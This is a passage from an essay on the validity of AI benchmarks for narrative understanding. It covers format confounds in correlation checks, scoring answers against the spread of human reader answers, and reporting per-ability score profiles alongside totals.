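1. Two tests of the same ability in different formats should have a correlation well above zero.
2. That correlation should be higher than the correlations between tests that share neither ability nor format.
3. It should also be higher than the correlations between tests of different abilities in the same format.
4. The abilities should be related to one another in the same pattern whichever format is used. This check needs at least three abilities.

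The "distinct" column passes the first three checks. The "one ability" column passes the first, but the correlations within an ability are no higher than the rest. The last column fails the third check badly. A researcher who used only multiple-choice questions would see a correlation of 0.80 between order and perspective in both the second and third cases, and could not tell whether a shared ability or a shared format produced it.

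A tester could just as easily make the opposite mistake by measuring order with multiple-choice questions and perspective with written answers. The correlation in the third case would then be 0.40, and the two might look like separate abilities. Comparing results across existing story tests carries the same risk, because Sakhawat and colleagues measured order with a table of symbols, Matlin and colleagues measured suspense with ratings, and *FocalLens* measures focalization with labels.

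Desai and colleagues found evidence that format matters a great deal in AI benchmarks. They compared tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal in three formats: multiple choice, free answers that must match exactly, and free answers graded by a language model. A shared format predicted a higher correlation between two tests more strongly than a shared subject did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they grouped the formats into just two categories, graded by a language model or not, a shared subject no longer predicted a higher correlation.

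They also found that tests of reasoning and tests of knowledge correlated about as strongly with each other as with tests of their own kind. Of the four capabilities, only summarisation was distinct from the others. However, they did not remove the effect of general ability, which could raise all these correlations, and their categories are much broader than "order" or "perspective".

This kind of comparison can also show that a test measures something other than what its name suggests. In one question from BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to identify who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information. A biased model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. A story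 test could have the same flaw. If models' scores on a perspective test correlated more strongly with their scores on plot questions than with those on other perspective tests, the test would probably be measuring memory for plot.

The main drawback is that this method needs many models. With 20 models, an observed correlation of 0.50 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.77, so a tester could barely distinguish the first column of the invented table from the second. With 50 models, the interval is still 0.26 to 0.68. The models also have to be reasonably independent of one another.

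### Scoring answers that differ

Readers can reasonably disagree about some questions, so a test that accepts only one answer marks some reasonable answers wrong. Hamilton and colleagues found that all but two of the benchmarks they surveyed accepted only one correct answer. *LitVISTA* accepted only one even for the roles of events, although its annotators' agreement on these was only 0.49 before they resolved their disagreements.

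This is a good reason to change the scoring but not to abandon separate tests, since disagreement would affect a combined test just as much and would be harder to notice there. Questions with a definite answer, such as whether the sale came before the accusation, can keep a single gold answer.

For the others, testers can collect answers from many readers and score a model against the distribution of those answers. Suppose testers ask 20 readers why the neighbour left the village. Twelve say the accusation drove him out, six say the reason is unclear from the text, and two say he had stolen the boat and feared arrest. The last answer contradicts the receipt, so it is a misreading and should earn no credit. Of the other 18 readers, two-thirds gave the first answer and one-third gave the second.

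The model then estimates how readers will divide between these two answers. Its score is

score = 1 − ½ × Σ |model's share − readers' share|

where the sum covers every accepted answer. If the model estimates 90% and 10%, its score is 1 − ½ × (0.23 + 0.23), or about 0.77. If it expects everyone to blame the accusation, it scores 0.67. An estimate of two-thirds and one-third would score 1.

Testers could instead ask the model the original question many times and count its answers, but this measures how much the model's own answers vary. In the study of Stephen King novels, GPT-4o gave almost the same labels every time, even though the annotators often disagreed. A model may be able to predict that readers will disagree and still give its single best answer every time.

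A simpler method is to ask the model for one answer and count how many readers gave the same one. The tester then needs to score people the same way. Two readers chosen at random from the 18 would agree only about 53% of the time, while a model that always chose the accusation would agree with 67% of them. The model's higher score would show only that it had picked the most popular answer, not that it was a better reader than they are.

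Either method needs more readers than most projects have used. With three annotators, the share who chose an answer can only be 0, one-third, two-thirds or 1, so one careless annotator can change it by a third. Somebody also has to decide which answers are misreadings, and two critics may disagree.

### A profile beside the total

Once the abilities have separate scores, a tester can report them as a profile. In the *LitVISTA* results, for example, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 have almost identical combined scores, 0.375 and 0.377. But GPT-4o got 0.25 for roles and 0.73 for links, while GPT-5.2 got 0.40 for roles and 0.36 for links. Anyone trying to improve either model would need to know which task it was failing.

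A total score can still be useful, for example to someone choosing a model to summarise novels, who may care more about overall performance than about individual abilities. But the total depends on how the tester weights the abilities, and there is no agreed weighting. It may also add little to what people already know about a model, since Kearns found that the dominant factor in one large set of benchmark scores was largely a proxy for model size.

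*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) defines a model's score for a capability as a weighted average of related benchmark scores, but warns that "aggregation alone does not secure construct validity". For example, averaging several tests of perspective doesn't prove that any of them measures perspective. The paper recommends checking whether the scores correlate with related capabilities and not with unrelated ones, as the theory predicts.

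Profiles are easy to overinterpret. A gap between two scores may only mean that one set of questions was harder. Human scores on the same questions would help show whether the gap is unusual. The gap could also be due to chance. With 50 questions per ability and scores around 80%, the difference between two scores has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. A 5-point margin would take roughly 500 questions per ability, or 2,000 for all four.
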